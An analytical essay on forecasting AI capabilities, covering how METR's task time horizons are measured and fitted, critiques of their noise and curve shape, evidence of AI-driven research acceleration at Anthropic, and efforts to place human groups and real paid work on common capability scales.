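METR fits its curve as if the human time for each task were known exactly. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Errors this large tend to exaggerate the length of the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time is an overestimate.

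To estimate how much the noise matters, Barry added more noise to the data, refitted the curves, and recorded how the horizons changed. He then extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons with no noise, which gave the 30% reduction in the table. The possible range is so wide because the method extends a trend to a point where there are no data.

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 re-analysis found that doubling times change by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves are less robust. Including the uncertainty in human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If all the human times are wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon changes by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%.

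A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress at the four-month rate. The factor applies to every horizon, so it shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people completed METR's harder tasks, either because METR assigned them those tasks or because only they could finish them. This would change the slope of the trend line. If the people who completed eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who completed eight-minute tasks, the slower group would have needed 16 hours for the long tasks. Progress from the short tasks to the long ones would then represent about seven doublings of the time horizon rather than six, and the true doubling time would be about a seventh shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

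Even if task times are measured perfectly, a time-horizon estimate depends on whose times are used. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a gap of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, models would reach a given horizon in maintainers' hours 9 to 17 months after reaching it in contractors' hours.

The doubling time would be the same whether tasks were measured by contractors' time or maintainers' time only if the ratio between the two were constant. The ratio might shrink on longer tasks, as contractors learn the project along the way, or grow if long tasks depend more on knowing the project's history. The comparison covered only a few repairs to one organisation's code, so it can't show which is more likely. Contractors' time is more relevant to a company choosing between a model and a freelancer, and maintainers'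 time to one deciding whether to replace its own staff.

People also fail long tasks, and METR's horizons don't account for this. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the length of the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR tested. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and the post projects human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

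Much of that speed could come from how similarly human and model success rates fall as tasks get longer. When two lines have similar slopes, a small shift in either one moves their crossing point a long way. If human log-odds fall 72% as steeply as the model's, the crossing point doubles 1 / (1 − 0.72) = 3.6 times as often as the model's own horizon, which matches the ratio of 6.8 to 1.9 months. The proposed measure does compare people and models under the same rule, but the date it gives is very sensitive to how often people failed, and some may have failed because they gave up.

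### Unequal steps between three minutes and five hours

In October 2026 Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Their simpler model is

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where t is the human time, α is the system's ability, and β is a slope that all systems share. In METR's version, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian use a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and require only that it never falls as time increases.

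Their second model comes from item response theory and gives every task its own difficulty. The time humans need for a task predicts part of its difficulty, and the family of similar tasks it belongs to accounts for another part. The model also allows for repeated attempts at a task to succeed or fail together. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%.

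The fitted difficulty barely changes with task length between 2 and 30 minutes and follows a nearly straight line elsewhere. In that range, a small gain in ability greatly lengthens the time horizon. A system that moves from a 4-minute to a 15-minute horizon is barely more likely to succeed at tasks of any length, though METR's chart would show almost two doublings.

To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both new models did better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, around the level of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the methods gave nearly the same curves, so the refit changes the earlier part of the trend more than the starting point for a forecast.

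Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Moss adds that the error would shift forecast dates by no more than about a year. Nguyen and Fithian's second model averages over this variation in difficulty, and its curves for the strongest systems nearly coincide with those of the straight-line version, so a tenfold error looks unlikely for those systems. Barry's alternative curves raise recent 80% horizons by up to 100%, whereas Moss's correction would lower them.

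Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. But they found that their estimates of ability (α), once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own horizon estimates do. METR's chart may therefore show general ability on these tasks, expressed in hours, rather than the length of task that a system completes half the time. They also see no reason to expect the straight-line relationship to continue beyond 30 hours, where the current tasks end. If difficulty flattened there too, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little improvement in the models.

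### An S-curve and the results that followed

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR had reported that the inflection point of such a curve would be far in the future.

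The S-curve fitted the 15 points much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours their curve, which they chose to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A 10% error is 15 minutes on a 150-minute horizon but half a minute on a 5-minute horizon. After squaring, the first error counts 900 times as much as the second, so a fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models.

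A simple S-curve can be tested against later results because its inflection point is at half its final height. On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August. If the fitted curve's inflection point was in June, between those values, its ceiling would be roughly three to four and a half hours. With the revised January 2026 figures for the same two models, the ceiling would be four to seven hours.

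Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the interval went down to five hours, so that estimate alone didn't rule out the higher ceiling. The figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May ruled it out.

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, in which two technologies multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

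The base term represents what a model gains from its size, data and ordinary training, and the reasoning term represents what it gains from training to work through problems step by step. Each term follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning term applies only to models with that training. The estimated inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

The S-curve model's forecasts were close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026, so results before then can't distinguish between the two, but they show that both were too low. The seven-month trend gave about five hours for June 2026, a third or less of Mythos Preview's horizon. This gap is harder to explain with the S-curve model. If base ability had almost stopped growing and reasoning was halfway to its limit, the horizon could at most double from five hours to about ten.

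More generally, they argue that several successive S-curves can look like one exponential. They prove a version of this for a product of k S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. At first all k factors grow together and the product rises like eᵏˣ, where x is time. As each factor levels off, the coefficient of x in the exponent falls by about one, until the last factor saturates and growth ends. A trend line fitted to the early data would not predict this slowdown.

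On a logarithmic axis, however, the growth of a product of S-curves can slow down but never speed up, because the logarithm of each S-curve bends downwards. METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024. The theorem is consistent with that only if a new technology joins partway through, as reasoning did, so the forecast depends on whether another will follow. Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the technology, and present their work as a plausible alternative rather than a refutation.

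### Straight, broken and accelerating trends

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted later results. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is closer to real forecasting than measuring how well a curve fits the data used to draw it.

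They applied the test to four measures: METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score that combines many benchmarks), an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, progress since 2023 had sped up, and two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted it best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

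On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

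The finding supports a break in the trend around 2024, but it doesn't establish which curve progress has followed since. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well as the two straight lines did. Extending the straight lines means reasoning models keep improving at their present pace, while the hyperbolic curve, the fastest of the eight, reaches infinity on a finite date. None of the candidates levels off, so the test compared only steady and faster growth and could not have supported Ge and colleagues' S-curve.

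### METR's study inside Anthropic

A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying whether the company's use of AI was speeding up its research. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that rate, Anthropic would make about two years of its earlier progress in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

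METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval. It thinks the pace has probably doubled on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known site, reports that other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which is outside the 95% interval for Anthropic alone. The interval evidently covers chance variation within one analysis, but not the choice of models.

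METR says the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Alternatively, Anthropic may have made a single jump and then returned to its old pace. For example, if a hypothetical company's models usually gain 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds an extra 9, they gain 19 points that year, or 1.9 times the usual rate, but only 10 the next. If the pace had changed lastingly, they would gain 19 again.

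Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers a single jump at Mythos a valid reading of Anthropic's public models. He argues that the company's unreleased models rule out that reading because they continue the faster trend. The Indian Express reports that METR saw results for three such models, which finished training between July and October 2026. These results are the best evidence against a single jump, but a few months of results can't show how long the faster trend will last.

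Whether the current acceleration continues depends partly on its cause. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If AI is the main cause, better models could speed up research further. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it changed its view several times as it received more detail and isn't confident in its conclusion.

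Staff reports are a poor measure of the speed-up. In informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier. But capabilities improved at about twice the old rate. People may overestimate their gains, and work that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish, may limit the overall gain.

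Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

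The redactions don't obviously favour a higher estimate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August and concluded that the report understated the acceleration. But readers have to trust how METR weighed the evidence, and forecasters can't fit a different curve to the redacted data.

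Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a new trend. Still, growth could be rapid on well-specified tasks and slow on messy ones, in which case no single curve would fit both.

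### Whether "accelerating" depends on the axis

A claim that progress has doubled its pace requires an interval scale, on which every unit represents the same amount of AI capability. Nobody has shown that benchmark percentages, capability indices or time horizons meet this requirement.

The same time-horizon measurements look like explosive growth on a linear axis and fairly steady growth on a logarithmic one. On METR's corrected figures, the horizon rose from about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If hours measured capability directly, that one upgrade would account for more than half of all progress to date, which few people would accept. On a logarithmic axis, it accounts for 1.3 of the 14.4 doublings since GPT-2 in 2019, or about 9% of the progress since then.

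The capability index has a related weakness, since the size of the gaps between models depends on the equation chosen to link ability to benchmark scores. Chess ratings avoid this problem because being good at chess largely means winning games, whereas answering benchmark questions is only a sign of the broader abilities that people want to forecast.

Agreement between the index and time horizons is also weaker evidence of acceleration than it appears. Both began to rely more on long, multi-step problems as reasoning models arrived, and such problems magnify small improvements. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 95% to 97%, its success rate on a task with 20 independent steps rises from 0.95²⁰ = 36% to 0.97²⁰ = 54%. A steady improvement in reliability could therefore look like acceleration on both measures. That would also fit WeirdML's straight line, since WeirdML is a single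 benchmark whose mix of problems did not shift toward longer ones. Epoch's explanation, that developers trained models for the other tests, fits the straight line equally well.

Some comparisons of speed don't depend on how the index spaces its scores. If one company's models take ten months to go from a score of 140 to 150 and another's take five, the second company covered that range twice as fast under any spacing. METR's figure of 1.9 does depend on the spacing, because it compares Anthropic's progress over a lower range of scores with its progress over a higher one.

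The best defense of time horizons is that they can be useful without measuring ability. An hour of human work is a real unit with a true zero, and employers already use it to set wages and plan projects. "The horizon doubles every four months" is a claim about the length of tasks that models complete, and later results can confirm or refute it whether or not ability is growing exponentially. A company that wants to know when models will handle week-long software projects does not need an interval scale of intelligence.

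This reply works only where the time a task takes humans predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian found a strong relationship across METR's software tasks as a whole, despite the flat region. They also cite weak relationships in METR's attempt to extend the method to video understanding and in a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which covered a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

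## Placing human groups on a common capability scale, 2025 to 2026

A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks and, unlike a time horizon, does not depend on how long the tasks take people. But its units don't correspond to levels of human ability, so if one model scores 2.5 and another 2.0, a reader can tell only which is ahead. In 2026 a research group tried to fix this by entering groups of people into such an index as if they were models.

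### How the Rosetta Stone model works

Ho and colleagues predict a model's score from its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D and slope α:

score = σ(α(C − D))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. If the slope is steep, scores climb quickly from near zero to near 100% as models improve. Epoch AI likens C to a chess player's rating and D to a chess puzzle's rating.

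The original GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score σ(2 × (1.60 − 2)) = 31% and GPT-5 would score σ(2 × (2.65 − 2)) = 79%. On an easier hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, they would score 83% and 93%. The same difference in capability therefore produces a gap of 48 percentage points on the harder benchmark and 10 on the easier one.

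The researchers estimate these capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores by finding the values that minimize the squared errors plus a small penalty on extreme values. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 73% on the older and 27% on the newer. Its log-odds are 1 and −1, so the newer benchmark is 2 units harder. If another model is tested only on the newer benchmark and scores 50%, its capability is 1 unit above the first model's. Links between benchmarks also allow comparisons between models that were never given the same test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks.

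The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction, nor would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1.

A single number can't fully describe a model, but it predicts scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which comes from a game of guessing where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

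The S-curve is less certain than the ranking. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well. The choice between them matters little for a model that scores 50%, but a lot near the top of a test, where human baselines often are. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the S-curve puts a test-taker who scores 90% at 2.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while a straight line that is equally steep in the middle puts them at 1.6. For a score of 99%, the figures are 4.6 and 2.0.

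Companies can also train for popular tests. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks whose results AI companies publish and from benchmarks the companies ignore. The first set of estimates was 0.12 units higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### The trend and the current record

The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. When the researchers repeatedly dropped some benchmarks at random, the median rate hardly changed. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42. The researchers extended the 0.55 trend for three years and projected a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

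To make that number more concrete, they fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives about three hours, compared with METR's first estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon multiplies by exp(3.69 × 0.55) = 7.6 each year, so it doubles about every four months.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the model as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the 2025 paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. An AI model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI score. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may report only their best results, and tries to limit the effect by running some tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.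 It also warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very good in its field.

In a table from early September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The highest score in the table is 162.5, for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Globaia, a website that redraws Epoch's data, gives a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

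A rise from 162.5 to 174 in five months would be about twice the usual pace. Part of the rise may come from recalculation, because Epoch refits the whole index when it adds results. For example, the original GPT-4 has 126 points in Epoch's table and 122 on Globaia's page. Globaia asks whether the November jump is a one-off.

### People entered as models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human scores to the Rosetta Stone data in 2026. It collected the scores from the papers that introduced the benchmarks and from later tests, sorted the people tested into groups, and treated each group as one more model with a few results. The fitting procedure then estimated each group's capability.

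| Group | Capability | Scores behind it | When models passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% | Late 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% | Early 2024 |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% | 2025 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | Not yet at publication |
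| Top Performer | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% | Forecast for October 2027 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same capability as the Domain Expert. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, had a capability of 2.81. The lab fitted a straight line to the three best models at each date and forecast that it would reach 4.53 in October 2027, with a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028. The lab advises readers to treat this date with caution because benchmarks are imperfect and there are few human scores.

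The top group consists of two people: a mathematics olympiad medallist who solved 18 of 20 MATH problems, and a top player of the game on which GeoBench is based. The lab entered the medallist's score for MATH Level 5, the hardest level, although the 20 problems came from all five levels.

Models matched the medallist's 90% in 2024. That score alone can't put someone far above the best model of 2025, so the high placement must come mainly from the game player. GeoBench is also one of the benchmarks that the Rosetta Stone model predicts worst. The October 2027 forecast is therefore largely about when AI will match one excellent player at recognising places in photographs. Extending the trend in GeoBench scores would answer that question more directly.

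The other placements have problems too. Two of the three Domain Expert figures are for the same questions, and one of those two comes from people whose answers helped select the questions. The third is an estimate rather than the score of experts who took the test. The Skilled Generalist's 21.9% on GPQA Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing. The Rosetta Stone curve starts at zero rather than at the chance score, so someone who guessed at random on this test would rank above the Skilled Generalist.

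For the committee of experts, the FrontierMath figure includes every problem that at least one of eight teams solved. The finance figure is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not the share of answers they got right. Ho and colleagues also suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them. If it does so for FrontierMath, a committee that solved 35% of the problems would look more capable than it was.

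### When average people outrank experts

The lab used 30 of the 38 benchmarks for these results. It left out eight tests that are easy for most people but have been hard for models, such as predicting where a ball will land in a picture. When it included them, the Average Human rose above both the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert.

This happens because the method infers difficulty from the models' failures. Three volunteers got every question right on the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, which models struggled with, so they appear to have done something extremely difficult. A score of 100% has no finite position on the S-curve, and only the penalty on extreme values keeps the estimate within bounds. Hardly anyone gave such tests, which are easy for people, to chemists or mathematicians. Their scores come from the hardest scientific questions, so the index doesn't account for their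 ability to do simpler tasks, such as following a bouncing ball.

The lab tested this explanation by adding guessed scores for the missing combinations. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the Average Human, but the Average Human still ranked higher than seemed plausible. The lab concluded that this was probably also due to missing data, since no average people had taken the hard tests.

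Leaving out the eight benchmarks restores the expected order, but the lab excluded them because they disturb it. The resulting scale covers technical and scientific tests on which people and models find roughly the same things difficult. In its summary, the lab limits the result to technical and scientific skills, and it warns in a separate note that a Domain Expert score does not mean a model can replace experts in their work.

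A reader objected that the claims were clearly untrue in some sense, because average people, skilled generalists and experts all still have jobs. The reader thought the group names obscured a simpler finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, which METR's studies had already made obvious. The lab replied that real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and had done worse than the leading models. That reply is fair for GPQA but not for MMLU, because MMLU's expert figure is an estimate.

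### October 2027 or late 2028

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 1.72 units below the Top Performer (4.53 − 2.81). At 0.55 units a year, models would need 3.1 years to close the gap, reaching the Top Performer in September 2028. The lab's date is about 2.2 years after GPT-5's release (eleven months plus one year and three months), so its line must rise at roughly 0.8 units a year.

Part of the difference probably comes from the size of the unit. WinoGrande, which fixed the original scale, is on the lab's list of tests that are easy for people, so the lab presumably removed it and needed another anchor. The distance from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 is 0.98 units in Ho and colleagues' table. On the lab's scale it is slightly less than 1.27, because Claude 3 Opus is just above the Skilled Generalist. The same progress is therefore about a quarter more units on the lab's scale, so 0.55 original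 units a year becomes about 0.69.

The forecast date also depends on the period used to estimate the rate. The average since 2023 is 0.55 units a year, but Ho and colleagues found a rate of 0.35 before a break in April 2024 and 0.69 after it. Using the later rate gives an earlier date.

| Rate in the original units | Date if the lab's units are the same | Date if the lab's units are a fifth smaller |
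|---|---|---|
| 0.55 a year, average since 2023 | September 2028 | February 2028 |
| 0.69 a year, since April 2024 | February 2028 | August 2027 |

The lab's forecast lies between the dates in the right-hand column. The forecasts differ because they use data from different past periods and probably different units, although both are described as a straight line on the Rosetta Stone scale. Nothing suggests an arithmetical error in either forecast.

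Later scores support the earlier dates. If the conversion is right, the Top Performer would be at about 183 on the ECI. At 14 points a year, models would reach that score in November 2027 if we start from Claude Fable 5's score in June 2026, or in the summer of 2027 if we start from Globaia's figure for November 2026. But the Top Performer's score is less certain than the rate of progress. Using a straight line instead of the S-curve could easily move the Top Performer down by half a unit, which would bring the lab's date forward by seven or eight months.

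### Four abilities instead of one

Even among models, the one with the higher overall capability often scores lower on some tests, although a single scale implies that it should score higher on all of them. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second pattern besides general capability, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness." These reversals are much larger between people and models.

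In September 2026 the policy lab published a version with four abilities. Its equation amounts to

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)

where a₁ to a₄ are the test-taker's abilities, w₁ to w₄ are the weights that the benchmark gives them, d is the benchmark's difficulty and g is the score expected from guessing. The last term corrects the earlier version's treatment of multiple-choice tests.

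An invented example shows how this allows a model to score below a person on one test and above them on another. A puzzle test has a difficulty of 1 and gives a weight of 2 to abstract reasoning and 0 to the other abilities. A four-option science exam has a difficulty of 2 and gives a weight of 2 to scientific knowledge. The model's ability is −0.5 in reasoning and 2 in science, while the person's is 1.5 in reasoning and 0.5 in science. The model scores 12% on the puzzles and the person scores 88%. On the exam, the model scores 91% and the person scores 45%.

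Estimating the extra abilities requires far more data than exist. The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, or about six per test-taker. In its first attempts, repeated runs of the same calculation produced two different sets of abilities.

The lab therefore added two assumptions. First, each human group must be at least as good on every ability as the groups ranked below it, so a Domain Expert is never worse than a Skilled Generalist and a committee is never worse than its members. The lab left some pairs unranked, such as Top Performers and committees of experts. Second, a new release in a model family, such as Claude Opus, is usually better than the previous one, especially after a long gap. Results can override the second assumption but not the first. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four abilities.

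The new version predicts held-out scores much better than a single scale does, and about nine-tenths of the improvement came before the lab added either assumption. Requiring the human groups to follow the assumed order did not measurably change the predictions. That order makes sense for scientific knowledge but is less obviously right for other abilities. A chemist with a doctorate may be no better than a computer science student at operating an unfamiliar program.

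The lab named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles, such as ARC-AGI | Above the Average Human, near the Skilled Generalist | Domain Expert in spring 2027, Top Performer in mid-2028 |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry | Probably above every human group | Already passed |
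| Agentic Capabilities | Long tasks, such as SWE-Bench Pro | Reaching the Skilled Generalist | Committee of Domain Experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Below the human groups | None |

The human lead on older tests means little, because nobody has tested models released since mid-2024 on the benchmarks that best define this ability. The lab made no forecast for this ability.

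The forecasts for Fluid Intelligence and Agentic Capabilities have a different weakness. The lab's list of human scores has none from Domain Experts on the three puzzle tests that define Fluid Intelligence. The Domain Experts' position, and so the date of spring 2027, comes mostly from the rule that they can't be worse than Skilled Generalists. Humans no longer lead models on one of the three tests, ARC-AGI-1, where Globaia gives the best model score as 98.5%, compared with 98% for the science and engineering graduates who took it.

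None of the three benchmarks that define Agentic Capabilities has a human score. The committee of experts, which models are forecast to pass by mid-2027, has results only for FrontierMath and for agreement on finance and legal questions. The lab says that the human groups are based on only a few measurements here, and that better measurements would help most in this area.

The scientific result looks better supported, since experts scored 43.3% on the hazardous chemistry questions and the best model scored 80.9%. But the lab reports that every model since 2023 ranks above the human groups on this ability, whereas in its first version, models passed Domain Experts only in 2025. The new date is hard to reconcile with results on GPQA Diamond, where no publicly available model matched the original experts' 81.2% until 2025. The experts' low scores on the hazardous-knowledge questions, which reward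 recall across a whole field, probably lower their estimated ability. The lab also interprets the result as a measure of breadth of recall more than of the ability to do science.

### Six runs against four

All ten runs found the same abilities, but four of them placed the human groups differently, on average 2.7 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 0.7 units higher on Fluid Intelligence. With those placements, models are about to pass every human group at agentic work but are still worse than average people at abstract puzzles.

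Both solutions fit the scores equally well. The lab based its main dates on the six runs that agreed and published the others in an appendix. The number of runs that end at each solution can depend on where the runs start, so agreement among six of the ten runs doesn't mean their solution has a 60% probability of being correct. The scores can't yet show whether the best models had passed average people at abstract puzzles.

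Even among the six, the dates are uncertain, with 95% ranges that extend several years beyond the central estimates, in some cases to 2035. The lab found that its intervals for individual scores were wider than the data required, so the model may overstate the uncertainty in scores, but this does not help in choosing between the two solutions.

The membership of the groups also changed between versions. The olympiad medallist moved from Top Performer to Domain Expert, and the 89.8% score on MMLU moved from Domain Expert to a new group, High School Top Performer. Top Performer now consists of the game player and the best human score on BIG-Bench Hard. The mid-2028 date for this group concerns a different ability and partly different people from the October 2027 date, so it is not a revision of that date.

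The lab plans to test the method by fitting it to older results and comparing its forecasts with later models. It also wants to run the old benchmarks on current models. New human data would improve the forecasts more. If a few dozen people from each group took the same puzzles, science questions and computer tasks, the lab could stop forcing the order of the groups and check whether the same order appears in the results.

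### Rating the task instead

Both versions infer a test's difficulty from who passed it, so missing results can badly distort the human positions. In the 2025 paper *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues instead wrote 18 rubrics describing what a question can demand, such as reasoning steps or specialist knowledge, and had a language model rate each question on every rubric. A model's ability on a rubric is the demand level at which it succeeds about half the time, much as its time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time.

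A question about a bouncing ball would keep its low rating for specialist knowledge no matter how many models got it wrong, so average people could not rank above chemists in knowledge by answering it. The result depends on whether the rubrics cover what makes a question hard and whether the ratings are accurate. Researchers would still have to test experts to place them on these scales, but could choose questions at the levels where the experts start to fail.

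## Comparing models with experts on real work, 2025 to 2026

Most of the tasks behind time horizons and capability indices were chosen because they were easy to score. Since 2025, several groups have instead taken tasks from paid work and asked professionals, project maintainers or colleagues whether the model's work was good enough. Models have matched or beaten experienced professionals in most comparisons on one such benchmark, but the best agent still fails five out of six projects on another.

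### Two benchmarks made from paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work. OpenAI has released 220 of them, with their instructions and reference files. To score a model, an expert compares its output with a professional's without knowing which is which, and gives a written reason for the choice.

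The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, so a model equal to the experts would score slightly more than 50%. If one comparison in ten were a tie, two equally good workers would each score 55%, from 45% wins and 10% ties. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the launch in autumn 2025, scored 47.6% on the 220 public tasks. OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. *GDPval* describes the launch models as "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality", which refers to finished documents rather than whole jobs.

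The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied the material, and reviewers narrowed 550 projects to 240. Each includes the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's finished work, the price and the reported working time. The median working time was 11.5 hours and the median price was $200, while the average working time was 28.9 hours. Human evaluators count a project as automated if a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

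The best agent automated six of the projects, or 2.5%, at launch in October 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable 5's score is based on 35 successes in 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators had scored the rest. It would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the remaining projects.

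Some of the gain came from better scaffolding around the models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the update, says that a second agent now reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for correction. The spending limit was also higher for Fable 5, at $150 per project compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more.

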